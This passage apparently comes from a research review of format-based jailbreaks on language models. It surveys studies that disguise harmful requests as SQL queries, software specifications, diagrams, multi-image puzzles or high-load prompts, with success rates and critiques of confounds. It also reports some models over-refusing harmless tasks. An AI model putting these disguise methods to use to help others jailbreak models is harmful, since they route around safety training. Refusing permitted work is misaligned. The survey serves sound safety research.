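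In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect harmful prompts from a model's activations. The probes were at least 98% accurate on prompts like those in their training data, but they caught 0% to 43% of the prompts in two other harmful sets. The team then replaced the harmful content with something harmless and kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a weapon became one about making bread. The probes wrongly labelled 63% to 92% of these prompts as harmful. After the team reworded the harmless prompts, accuracy recovered to at least 83%.

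Probes of this kind had apparently learned how harmful requests are usually phrased. A query or a program removes that phrasing, so a probe could fail to detect the harm whether or not the model detected it. Studies that pair harmful and harmless requests with the same wording, as Chowdhury and colleagues did, are less prone to this error. Experiments that change the model's behaviour by altering its activations are also stronger evidence than probe readings alone.

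*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models use much the same refusal direction in every human language tested, but in many languages they separate harmful prompts from harmless ones poorly. Code may similarly leave a model able to refuse but worse at recognizing when it should, although CodeAttack suppressed the refusal signal as well.

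### Does refusal only match patterns of words?

Yoosuf and colleagues conclude that safety training relies mostly on "token-level patterns" and doesn't recognise harmful concepts. They inferred this from the models' behaviour, without measuring anything inside the models. If refusals depended mainly on particular words, removing those words should eliminate most refusals, and keeping them should preserve refusals in any format.

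An experiment in *SpecCloak* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests both predictions. Five open models received 104 requests for malicious programs, in plain language and as software specifications, with the explicit risk words either kept or removed. The table shows the average refusal rates.

| Form of the request | Risk words kept | Risk words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 94% | 50% |
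| Specification | 2% | 1% |

The words matter, since removing them from plain requests nearly halved the refusals. But the models still refused half of the requests without them, so they must also have been responding to something else, such as what the program was supposed to do. The same words had almost no effect in a specification, where a simple word filter would still have caught them.

A more sophisticated kind of pattern-matching could still explain the figures. The models may have learned to refuse certain words combined with conversational phrasing. Besides changing the syntax, the specifications also gave the model a role, added technical detail and required code. The team found that the models' activations shifted towards those typical of writing code, and that pushing activations along the measured differences changed how often the models refused. The models may have treated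 the prompt as a programming task, which would make them less likely to refuse whatever words the prompt contained.

Models also often failed to carry out requests they didn't refuse. Mistral refused none of the specifications without risk words, but 53 of its 104 replies were degenerate text. Even an optimised version of the attack produced code that did what was requested only 28.9% of the time on average across eight models.

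Pattern-matching also doesn't easily explain how well models answer queries. A model that gives a relevant answer had the information it needed to judge the request, but the answer doesn't show that it did. A translator can likewise render each sentence of a long document accurately without considering the document's purpose.

Models can often recognise the harm in a request written as code, but they seem to do so more reliably when they first write out what it says. Zou and colleagues found that three of four models resisted the attack queries much better when told to restate them in plain language first. In the *BreakFun* experiments, safety checkers caught more of the attacks after copying out the readable text.

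## Do extra constraints weaken refusals?

Extra constraints may weaken refusals, but the closest experiments don't isolate their effect. Several attacks that embed a harmful request in a longer or more complicated task make models refuse less often, but each also changed something besides the number of constraints, such as the length of the prompt or how well it hid the harm. Extra constraints also make the task harder, which works against the attacker, though less so when the model is good at meeting them.

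### The claim about SQL

Yoosuf and colleagues argue that a SQL query adds constraints that "can grow boundlessly and affect alignment". They expect attacks to "focus more on instruction-following and less on safety" as models get better at complex queries. In the soup query, for example, a user could follow "vegetarian" and "at least four servings" with no onions, one pot, under 300 calories, and so on. Each condition gives the model more to work on, and the model may give less weight to whether it should answer at all.

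The paper says its evaluations demonstrate this, but none of its experiments, including those in the appendix, varies only the number of constraints. They compare one format with another, and single attacks with layered ones. The instructions for the rewriting model also limited SQL queries to eight columns and JSON schemas to eight fields. The number of conditions could still vary between queries, but the paper doesn't break down its results by number of conditions.

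The gap between JSON and SQL is also hard to explain by the number of constraints. A JSON schema can set a field's data type, maximum length and permitted values, and the example schema in the appendix uses all three. Yet the JSON prompts worked far less often than the SQL prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Layering also gives the model more work, but its effect on refusals was inconsistent. With the invented notation Sylph, a second layer cut Claude's refusal rate from 83.8% to 11.6% but raised Llama 3.2 90B's from 7.2% to 16.6%. With Symlogix, the other invented notation, Llama's refusal rate fell from 8.7% to 1.1%. A second layer mostly disguises the request further rather than adding conditions to it.

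A clean test would use one format and add conditions one at a time. It would pad the shorter queries with harmless filler, in case length alone weakens refusals, and the new conditions would have to leave the harm equally visible. For soup, that could mean comparing a six-condition query to a one-condition query padded to the same length with a long comment. Running harmless queries with the same structure would show whether the model could still do the task.

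### Longer prompts with more to do

In *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of cognitive load, an idea from psychology that people tend to make worse judgements when they have too much to keep in mind. Their low-load prompts were short and had one goal, while their high-load prompts were long, with several tasks and redundant background. In a harmless version, the low-load prompt would ask for a tomato soup recipe, and the high-load prompt would also ask for a dinner menu, a shopping list and a short history of soup.

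The experiment used the 520 requests in AdvBench and two reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Under high load, refusals fell from 112 (21.54%) to 21 (4.04%) on the 14-billion-parameter model, and from 152 (29.23%) to 3 (0.58%) on the 32-billion-parameter model. Chance can't explain drops this large.

The cause is much less clear, because length, the number of tasks and the amount of background all rose together. Besides this load, the attack worded the request as the model's own plan and supplied a template for the model's reasoning. The paper tests each of these three parts in turn, and the refusal rates with the part present are always 4.04% and 0.58%, the same as for the complete attack. Each test therefore seems to compare the complete attack with a version that lacks one part. If so, the load figures measure what load adds once the other two parts are in place, not what it would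 do to a plain request.

The wording had a large effect without any added load. In a separate set of tests, the 14B model refused 96.35% of requests worded in the third person and 11.73% of those worded in the first person. Switching between them adds hardly any text and no new tasks. The low-load attack apparently used first-person wording too, but its refusal rate was 21.54%, so the prompts must have differed in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

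Huang and colleagues counted refusals by keyword matching, so some non-refusals may have been confused replies. This probably matters little for the complete attack, because a separate classifier rated it successful on 94% of requests with the 14B model and 96% with the 32B model. But the paper gives no success rates for the low-load prompts, so we can't tell how much harmful answers increased, if at all, as refusals fell.

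Longer prompts may weaken refusals even without extra constraints. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that padding a harmful request with long, benign reasoning can weaken refusals. Such padding need not add constraints, so if it has this effect, an experiment whose more constrained prompts are also longer will overstate the constraints' effect. Chen and colleagues also cite *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) for evidence that competing constraints can reduce both performance and safety. That is closer to the claim about SQL, although competing constraints may behave differently from constraints that merely accumulate.

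### Larger and smaller diagrams

The most useful test of complexity so far is *StructBreak* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which turned harmful requests into diagrams of labelled boxes and arrows, then asked models that accept images to analyse the diagram and answer the question in it. With up to three attempts at each of 100 requests, the attack succeeded 92.0% of the time on average across six models. Rewording the same requests in text alone succeeded 51.7% of the time.

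The team then varied the size of the diagrams. The full versions had about 40 boxes, or nodes. For 50 of the requests, the team made one smaller version with at most 20 nodes and another with at most 10. For 30 requests, it also made a version with at most five. The table gives the success rates implied by the changes the paper reports.

| Model | About 40 nodes | 20 or fewer | 10 or fewer | 5 or fewer |
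|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 96% | 94% | 47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 92% | 90% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 94% | 84% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 98% | 98% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 80% | 96% | 100% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 98% | 96% | 50% |

Diagram size made almost no difference to the average between 10 and 40 nodes. It was 94% for the full diagrams, 96% with a limit of 20 nodes and 93% with a limit of 10. GPT-5 became somewhat easier to attack as the diagrams grew, while Claude became harder to attack. Luo and colleagues suggest that the extra boxes may have drawn Claude's attention away from the part that mattered to the attacker.

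With five nodes or fewer, the average fell to 45%. Luo and colleagues conclude that an attack needs a certain minimum of complexity to overload a model. But a five-node diagram also has less room for detail, so the harmful part makes up more of it and may be easier to notice. The 30 requests also weren't a random sample, because the team hand-picked ones whose meaning survived the cuts. The 45% is not far from the 51.7% for reworded text, so a tiny diagram may give the attacker little advantage over a sentence.

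For GPT-5, Luo and colleagues also calculated a complexity score for each diagram:

C = |E| × log₂|V|,

where |E| is the number of arrows and |V| the number of nodes. A diagram with 10 nodes and 12 arrows scores 12 × log₂10, or about 40. The attack succeeded 43% of the time on diagrams that scored up to 20 and 58% of the time between 20 and 40. Above 40, the rate was between 94% and 96% in every band, including for diagrams that scored over 200. The effect had therefore levelled off by about a dozen arrows. With success already near 95% there was little room for a further rise, but the result gives no support to the idea that ever more constraints keep adding to the pressure.

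In the main experiment, complexity and concealment also increased together, because when a test model refused, the software made the diagram larger and disguised more of the sensitive words. A control experiment rules out simple distraction as the main cause. Attaching an irrelevant photograph to the reworded requests lowered the average success rate from 51.7% to 47.8%. However, a photograph that the model can ignore is a much weaker demand than a diagram it has to follow.

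### One image or several

Chen and colleagues held the underlying request fixed, which most of these studies did not do. They built a benchmark of 2,676 prompts with two to four images each, and the harm appears only when the model connects the images. In a harmless version, the model might be shown a picture of raw tomatoes, then one of a bowl of soup, and have to say what happened in between.

One study compared two versions of each of 546 harmful requests, one that used several images and one that put the request in a single image, with the same language model and image generator for both. The version with several images succeeded more often on all five models tested. On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 19.4% with a single image to 65.2% with several. The smallest rise was on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, from 60.3% to 85.5%.

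The comparison favoured the prompts with several images. The team had revised each of them up to five times, until it drew a harmful answer from a small Qwen model and met several other criteria. The paper describes no such process for the single-image prompts, which followed an older method and stated the request more directly. Some of the gap must come from the extra revision and better disguise, and the experiment can't show how much comes from the harder reasoning.

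### Is there a limited budget for safety?

Most of these papers offer the same explanation, that a model has limited capacity and a demanding task leaves less of it for safety. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMBIT*, write this as a formula. Their attack cuts a picture into shuffled pieces, hides a keyword and presents the reconstruction as a contest that the model is losing. If R_total is the model's total capacity and R_task the amount that the task uses, the rest is available for safety:

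R_safety = R_total − R_task

P(safe) = σ(R_total − R_task − τ)

Here τ is the capacity needed for safety, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the surplus or shortfall into a probability. With invented values of 10 for total capacity and 4 for τ, the model is safe 95% of the time when a task uses 3 units, 50% when it uses 6, and 5% when it uses 9.

Hu and colleagues call their formula a conceptual model. They didn't measure capacity, the threshold or how much capacity a task uses, so the formula restates their hypothesis without testing it. It also implies that a harder task always makes a model less safe, which doesn't match their results. Cutting the picture into 16 pieces generally worked best, while 64 pieces could make the attack less successful because models could no longer reassemble the picture. The contest also gives the model a goal that conflicts with refusing, so competing objectives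 could explain the high success rates without any shortage of capacity.

It isn't obvious that a language model has such a budget. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so it does more computation on a longer task. These prompts presumably filled only a small part of the models' context windows, the maximum amount of text they can take in. Attention, however, does have a fixed total. At each step, a model gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes, and the weights add up to 1. Chen and colleagues and Luo and colleagues therefore both looked for signs of overload in the models' attention.

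Chen and colleagues used attention entropy, a measure of how widely the weights are spread. For weights a₁, a₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σₖ aₖ log₂ aₖ.

Attention entropy, H, is 2 bits when a model spreads its attention evenly over four tokens, and about 0.24 bits when it puts 97% on one token and 1% on each of the others. In four open models, unsafe replies to prompts with several images had lower entropy on average than safe replies, so attention was more concentrated. Chen and colleagues found no clear pattern with single images. They also checked that safe and unsafe replies were of similar length, which rules out length as the explanation for the difference in entropy. They suggest that the models may concentrate too much on solving the puzzle and neglect safety.

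A simpler reading is that a model focuses on the relevant parts of the puzzle when it understands it and spreads its attention widely when it doesn't. A misread puzzle usually produces a harmless reply, which the study counts as safe. The study's own breakdown makes this reading plausible, because fewer than 5% of each of the four models' safe replies were refusals. The rest were misunderstandings or unhelpful, evasive answers. The entropy gap therefore mostly separates harmful answers from unhelpful ones and is very little evidence of when a model refuses.

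Luo and colleagues measured two small open models' attention to the system prompt as they began to reply. When the input included a harmful diagram, this attention fell to almost nothing at nearly every layer, which they interpret as the diagram crowding out safety. Some drop is inevitable, because an image adds many tokens and attention weights must sum to 1. Attention to the system prompt is also an indirect measure of safety, since models often refuse without a system prompt.

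Llama 3.2 11B, one of the two models, is a problem for this account. Its attention to the system prompt also fell to almost nothing, yet the attack succeeded on it only 16% of the time. Either the model could refuse without attending to the system prompt, or it couldn't follow the diagram. Either way, the loss of attention wasn't enough to produce a harmful answer.

The two teams also treat opposite changes as signs of overload. Luo and colleagues found that attention in Llama's deeper layers was more spread out for the diagrams than for harmful text, while Chen and colleagues found it more concentrated in unsafe replies. Both findings can be true, since the first compares kinds of prompt and the second compares replies. But a theory that fits both predicts little until someone specifies in advance which change overload should cause. A better test would be to restore the lost attention and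 see whether refusals return.

### Models lose track of constraints

Extra constraints can also spoil an attack, because models are bad at meeting many of them at once. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on harmless writing tasks with one to 12 constraints. A task might ask for three paragraphs about soup in 40 to 60 words, without the letter "e". Simple programs, rather than a judge model, checked each of the 36 types of constraint.

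This study has controls that the attack studies lack. As the number of constraints grew, their average individual difficulty stayed about the same, and their order was random. Tasks made up of easy constraints showed the same collapse as tasks made up of hard ones.

The average chance of meeting any one constraint fell gradually. With k constraints in the prompt, it was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1),

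so each extra constraint lowered it by about 8% of its previous value. The chance of meeting all of them fell much faster. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, dropped below 50% at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

Vasileva tested whether constraints interfere with one another and found that their failures were almost independent, with an average correlation of 0.067. A model's chance of meeting all the constraints is therefore roughly the product of its chances of meeting each one. (Multiplying the overall average of 41% by itself eight times would give less than 0.1%. The actual figure is much higher because it mixes strong and weak models, and easy and hard constraints.)

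This is less of a problem for an attacker than the figures suggest, because a harmful answer that runs over its word limit is still harmful. Compliance also fell twice as fast for constraints on the structure of the text, such as the number of sentences or paragraphs, as for constraints on individual words. Models still complied fairly well when asked for a particular word or a JSON record. A database query mostly specifies named fields and matching values, so a model might be able to follow more than five or six such constraints.

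Vasileva suggests that an attacker could use many constraints to overwhelm the safety-related ones, but didn't test this. The study also used 444 prompts with contradictory constraints to find out which ones the models would give up. When told to include "telephone" and avoid the letter "e", the models usually included the word and never avoided the letter. When told to use no digits but include numbers that add up to a given total, they obeyed the ban 91% of the time and never produced the total. They broke the prohibition in the first case and usually obeyed it in the second, so no general rule predicts how they would rank a safety rule.

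Refusing may work differently from meeting a constraint, because a model usually refuses in its first few words, whereas a word limit has to hold until the end of the reply. More constraints could even lead to more refusals. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about half of the feasible tasks they failed, although the tasks were harmless, while the Llama and Grok models refused fewer than 1% of theirs. The GPT models presumably refused because the tasks looked impossible.

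Even if extra work reduces refusals, the attacker may gain nothing. When Yoosuf and colleagues encoded plain requests as strings of letters and digits, Llama 3.2 90B refused only 8.6% of the prompts. But the attack succeeded on 5.4% of the requests, because the model tended to stop at the decoding step without answering.

### A toy model with both effects

A toy model shows how weaker refusals and poorer comprehension could combine. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time when there are no extra constraints, and that each constraint multiplies the refusal rate by 0.8. Suppose also that the model has a probability p of handling each constraint correctly, and that the attack fails if it mishandles any of them. With k constraints,

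success = (1 − 0.9 × 0.8^k) × p^k.

The first factor is the chance that the model doesn't refuse, and the second is how well it understands the whole task. The table compares a model that handles each constraint 95% of the time with one that does so 99% of the time.

| Constraints | Refusal rate, both models | Success with p = 0.95 | Success with p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
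| 5 | 29% | 55% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 54% | 82% |
| 20 | 1% | 35% | 81% |

At first, each added constraint helps the attacker by reducing refusals. Once few refusals remain, further constraints mainly cause mistakes. The attack success rate peaks at about 57% with seven constraints for the weaker model, and at about 83% with 14 for the stronger one.

The two models refuse equally often at every step, but with 20 constraints the attack succeeds 35% of the time on one and 81% of the time on the other. The second model is more dangerous here only because it follows instructions better. In a real experiment, researchers could easily mistake this gap for evidence that the second model had weaker safety training.

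The result depends on the assumption that each constraint reduces refusals, which nobody has properly tested. If the refusal rate stayed at 90%, adding constraints would only lower the attacker's success rate. Ten constraints would lower it from 10% to 6% on the weaker model and to 9% on the stronger one.

The formula also treats refusal and comprehension as independent, but a model that can't parse a request may also fail to detect that it should be refused. The same confusion could therefore lower both the refusal rate and the success rate. Attack success rates alone can't separate these effects, so researchers would also need to count refusals and measure comprehension on harmless requests with the same constraints.

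## Are models that follow instructions better easier to jailbreak?

Existing models show no consistent link between following instructions well and being easy to jailbreak. No published study appears to have compared models' scores on IFEval or IFBench with how often format-based jailbreaks succeed on them. The nearest evidence concerns general capability or other kinds of attack, and it is mixed. A model has to follow instructions fairly well before an elaborate attack can work on it. But the best instruction-followers tend to be recent models from companies that put a lot of work into safety, and some of those are among the hardest to attack.

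All of this evidence comes from comparing models that differ in many ways, so it can't show whether training a given model to follow instructions better would make it easier to jailbreak.

### Capability, instruction-following and size

Papers on this question often run together three quantities: general capability, instruction-following and the number of parameters.

General capability usually means performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 such tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test results along which the models differ most. That score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results. Other studies rely on one test, often MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. IFEval more narrowly tests whether a model meets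 conditions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for 22 open models, which show that size, general capability and instruction-following do not always rise together. Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 2 70B both scored about 33% on MMLU-Pro, although the Llama model has more than 20 times as many parameters. The Qwen model scored higher on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, with 53% against 43%.

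The same team trained the refusals out of these models so that they could serve as attackers. This made Qwen2.5 72B worse at following instructions, cutting its IFEval score from 75% to 57%. Its MMLU-Pro score only fell from 63% to 62%, so instruction-following can change a lot while general capability stays almost the same.

Across models, however, instruction-following and capability usually rise together. Scores on MT-Bench, which rates how helpful a model's answers are over a conversation, had a correlation of 0.79 with Ren and colleagues' capability score. If a study finds that more capable models are easier or harder to jailbreak, it is therefore hard to tell whether instruction-following is the reason.

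IFEval scores and rankings also change when the scoring is stricter. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) counted a task only if the model also got altered versions of it right. The best of 26 open models fell from 92.1% to 71.0%, and the worst from 58.0% to 22.2%. One model rose from a tie for 17th place to seventh. A comparison between IFEval scores and jailbreak success could therefore give different answers depending on which score it used.

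### Evidence that better models are easier to attack

Following a format and recognising harm are partly separate skills, and developers have far more opportunities to train the first. Almost any useful task can teach a model to fill in a JSON record correctly, but only safety training teaches it to refuse when the content would be harmful. If format-following improves faster than harm recognition, newer models could refuse more plain harmful requests and still become more vulnerable to formatted ones.

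Yoosuf and colleagues expect something like this, although their own direct attacks worked more often on the 3B Llama model than on the 90B one.

*Involuntary Jailbreak* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Its single fixed prompt typically worked in more than 90 of 100 attempts on leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4. Weak models tended not to produce unsafe answers, which the paper attributes mainly to poor instruction-following. Some of the strong models seemed to identify which questions were unsafe and answered them anyway.

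The paper apparently judged instruction-following by how well each model carried out the attack prompt, which makes the explanation somewhat circular. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are also exceptions, because they were capable but resisted the prompt. However, they often refused a version with the unsafe part removed, so some of their resistance was over-refusal.

The *Safetywashing* results give weak support to the same side. Ren and colleagues compared their capability score with each model's resistance to three kinds of jailbreak:

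| Attack | Correlation between capability and resistance |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| TAP, in which another model writes and revises the prompt | −0.43 |
| GCG, which adds a string of characters found by automated search | −0.28 |

Resistance here is the share of attacks that failed, so a negative correlation means that attacks succeeded more often against more capable models. With 26 models, only the TAP correlation is distinguishable from zero, and only barely. Several models came from the same families, so there are fewer than 26 independent cases. The least capable included a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which may have been too weak to produce an answer harmful enough to count. The correlations with training compute were weaker still, between −0.09 and −0.23.

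A successful attack on a stronger model may also do more damage. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models knew much more about subjects relevant to biological, chemical and computer attacks, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.88. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models also lose less of their accuracy when jailbroken. Two models with the same attack success rate could therefore pose quite different risks.

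### Evidence that stronger models resist better

Panfilov and colleagues ran the largest study supporting the opposite view. They tested more than 600 pairs of models, using one model in each pair to try to get the other to answer harmful requests. The pairs covered 29 targets, and the attacks used four methods, including PAIR and TAP. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 requests. For each pair, the researchers kept only the success rate of the best method.

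Attackers with higher MMLU-Pro scores succeeded more often, and targets with higher scores gave in less often. What mattered most was the gap between the two. To measure it, the team converted each score p, written as a fraction, with the logit function:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, the gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t).

For each target, they then fitted a straight line between the gap and the logit of the attack success rate. The line they used for forecasts, which takes the median over the targets, is

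logit(ASR) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

For an attacker that scores 60% on MMLU-Pro, it gives these success rates:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Gap | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.81 | 65% |
| 60% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | −0.98 | 8% |

If this pattern held for every kind of attack, jailbreaking would get harder as models improved, at least for an attacker whose abilities stayed the same.

Format-based jailbreaks may not follow it. All four methods resemble human persuasion, and the attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in subjects such as psychology than with their scores in science and engineering. QueryAttack doesn't use a SQL query to persuade the model. It fills in a fixed template, which takes little skill, so a more capable target may not gain a similar advantage over the query's writer.

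The steep part of the decline also coincides with a switch from open models to closed commercial ones, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o-series. The closed models were the only targets that clearly outscored every attacker. The team measured the open models' MMLU-Pro scores itself but took the closed models' scores from their developers or an outside testing company, so the two sets may not be comparable. Capability accounted for 83% of the variation in the targets' vulnerability, but only after the team left out four early Llama models.

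A developer's choices can evidently matter more than a model's capability. Those four models were far more robust than their capability would predict, and Panfilov and colleagues suggest that this came from unusually heavy safety training, which also caused over-refusal in the Llama 2 models. Later Llama models lost this advantage and returned to the general trend.

Panfilov and colleagues describe their result as consistent with *Safetywashing*, but they seem to have misread the sign of its correlations. They take a negative correlation to mean that attacks succeed less often on more capable models. Ren and colleagues counted failed attacks in *Safetywashing*, so a negative correlation means that attacks succeed more often on those models. The two studies disagree, although they used different models and only one tested attackers of varying strength against each target.

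### Agents and rules

*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing instruction-following itself with safety. The study tested 13 models as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The 570 cases included ordinary users with unclear requests and malicious users who tried to steer the agent into causing harm. With a malicious user, an agent counted as safe only if it recognised the bad intent and refused or stopped before doing any damage.

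Models that followed instructions better generally behaved more safely. The scores with malicious users suggest that other differences between the models may explain much of this:

| Model | Safe with malicious users |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.6% |

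Model size made almost no difference within the Llama and Qwen families. The update from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 raised the score by 51 percentage points, which seems far too much to come from better instruction-following alone. Chen and colleagues also credit safety training and better reasoning.

One of the nine risks in the benchmark is that an agent does exactly what the user said and ignores what the user obviously meant. GPT-5.1 was safer than GPT-5 on the other eight risks but less safe on this one, scoring 27.4% against GPT-5's 50.0%. Better instruction-following may therefore help safety when it means understanding what someone wants, but may not when it means following their words literally.

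A second run raises doubts about the benchmark's rankings. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe in 94% of the cases involving prompt injection or jailbreaks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in none of them. When the team reran ten of these cases for another experiment, Claude was safe in 20% and DeepSeek in 70%. Ten cases is a small sample, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. The team may have used different criteria in the rerun.

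*Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models obey rules that the user doesn't mention. Each of 13 models received a regulation, a set of tools and a request that left out the safety steps the regulation required. For example, a user might ask for an account to be created and access granted, without saying that the model must verify the person first. A model passed if the program it wrote completed the task and broke none of the rules.

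More capable models generally passed more often, partly because a model that can't complete the task can't pass. Larger models in the GPT-5 series also tended to commit fewer rule violations, but Gemini Pro often committed more than the smaller Gemini Flash.

The form of the request also mattered. In the smart-home tasks, GPT-5 passed 75% of the time when the user set out the steps and 28% when the user gave only the goal. The regulation was in the prompt both times, so obeying it was also a kind of instruction-following. A model can therefore follow the user's instructions well and still neglect others it has received.

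*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested the personal advice that 15 models gave to people whose options were limited by war, poverty or the law. Claude Opus 4.8's advice was 24% more practicable than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but no safer to follow. Neither this test nor the one on regulations involved jailbreaks, so they bear only on the broader idea that models become safer as they become more capable.

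### Safe, or unable to follow the attack?

Small models can look safe against ciphers because they misread them, and weak agents can look safe for a similar reason. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this confusion of inability with safety in agents that operate a phone. They collected 700 moments at which the next tap could matter for safety. In one, a user has asked for a song, but downloading it requires a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to pay without asking. An agent that taps an irrelevant part of the screen avoids the unsafe action without taking the safe one.

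AutoGLM 9B, the weakest of the eight agents, avoided the unsafe action in 90.5% of cases, but it took the safe action in only 19.0% and did nothing useful in the other 71.5%. A test that counted only unsafe actions would have ranked it above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took the unsafe action slightly more often but the safe one more than three times as often.

An experiment supports this reading. When the team withheld the screenshots from some of the agents, the average share of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but the share of useless actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. The agents looked safer because they were less capable, not because they were more careful.

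Agents that performed better on general phone tasks took relevant actions more often (correlation 0.906), but general performance was only weakly correlated with how often those actions were safe (0.239). Tang and colleagues conclude that general ability doesn't reliably predict safe choices. That may be right, but with only eight agents, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.56 and 0.81. The low figure also depends heavily on one agent, AutoGLM, without which the correlation is about 0.71.

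The type of agent seems to matter at least as much. For the four general-purpose models, 60% to 88% of relevant actions were safe. The range was 20% to 67% for the four models built specially for operating devices. MobileAgent 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did almost equally well on ordinary phone tasks, but 31% of MobileAgent's relevant actions were safe, compared with 88% of Claude's.

A simpler version of the toy model for added constraints can reconcile the conflicting results on jailbreaks. Let u be the chance that a model understands a disguised request well enough to answer it, and r the chance that it refuses a request it has understood. Then

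ASR = u × (1 − r).

With invented figures, three models might compare like this:

| Model | u | r | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18% |
| Stronger, with ordinary safety training | 0.90 | 0.20 | 72% |
| Strong, with thorough safety training | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5% |

Better instruction-following appears to make models less safe when only the first two models are compared, but safer when only the last two are.

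The trend should therefore depend on how hard the attack is to read. Nearly every recent model can read a short SQL query, so u is close to 1 and the models differ only in how often they refuse. Layered attacks and the diagrams in *StructBreak* are harder to read, so a low success rate for these attacks may reflect a low u rather than frequent refusals.

Panfilov and colleagues mention earlier work in which Huang, Li and Tang taught models a new code within the prompt. Highly capable models refused more consistently, while weaker ones often weren't able to produce anything harmful. Models can still struggle with even simple codes. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) left one of the simplest ciphers, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, out of its accuracy tests because models applied the shift inconsistently. As models get better at such codes, attacks that now fail because models don't understand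 them may begin to work, unless refusals also improve.

### What else differs between the models

Safety training is probably the most important confounder. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the models' average vulnerability to adversarial prompts went from 0.25 to 0.49 when the safety data was changed. Two models with the same size and IFEval score could differ this much because their developers chose different examples of what to refuse.

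Newer models tend to follow instructions better, and their developers have also had longer to train them against known attacks, so a comparison of old and new models could make instruction-following look protective when it isn't. Many of the models that follow instructions best are also available only as commercial products, where filters outside the model may explain a low jailbreak success rate.

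The judging methods that Huang and colleagues examined sometimes mistakenly count a harmless reply as a successful jailbreak because it follows the prompt's instructions. A model that fills in every requested field with harmless content could then appear more vulnerable than one that gives a muddled reply.

Comparing models from one developer removes some of these problems. Panfilov and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that GCG attacks work less well on larger models within the Qwen2.5 family. For structured queries, it is possible to put their IFEval scores for five Llama models beside the success rates that Zou and colleagues reported for QueryAttack with any style allowed:

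| Model | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | QueryAttack ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40% | 17% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 41% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53% | 32% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 60% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 59% | 92.9% |

The correlation between IFEval score and the attack's success is about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with only five models. The models with the lowest and highest IFEval scores were the two easiest to attack. The two 70B models had almost the same MMLU-Pro score, so general capability doesn't explain why the newer one, Llama 3.3, resisted the attack better.

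That newer model also scored lower on IFEval, but this is weak evidence that better instruction-following makes a model easier to jailbreak. IFEval scores depend on the test settings, so the two models' ranking could change, and Meta changed more than instruction-following between the two releases. A larger comparison would need to send every model the same harmful requests both in plain language and as queries, because the attack success rate also depends on how readily a model refuses requests in general.

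## Does training for instruction-following make a model less safe?

Further training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, sometimes drastically, but better instruction-following doesn't seem to be the main cause. The training method matters more, and so does whether the examples teach the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Developers also train models directly to meet constraints, using a program to check each answer. This can make the answers worse. Its effect on refusals is still unclear, because two of the most detailed accounts of such training include no safety test in their main results. Training a model to follow instructions can also make it safer, because safety rules are instructions too.

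### Fine-tuning on harmless instructions

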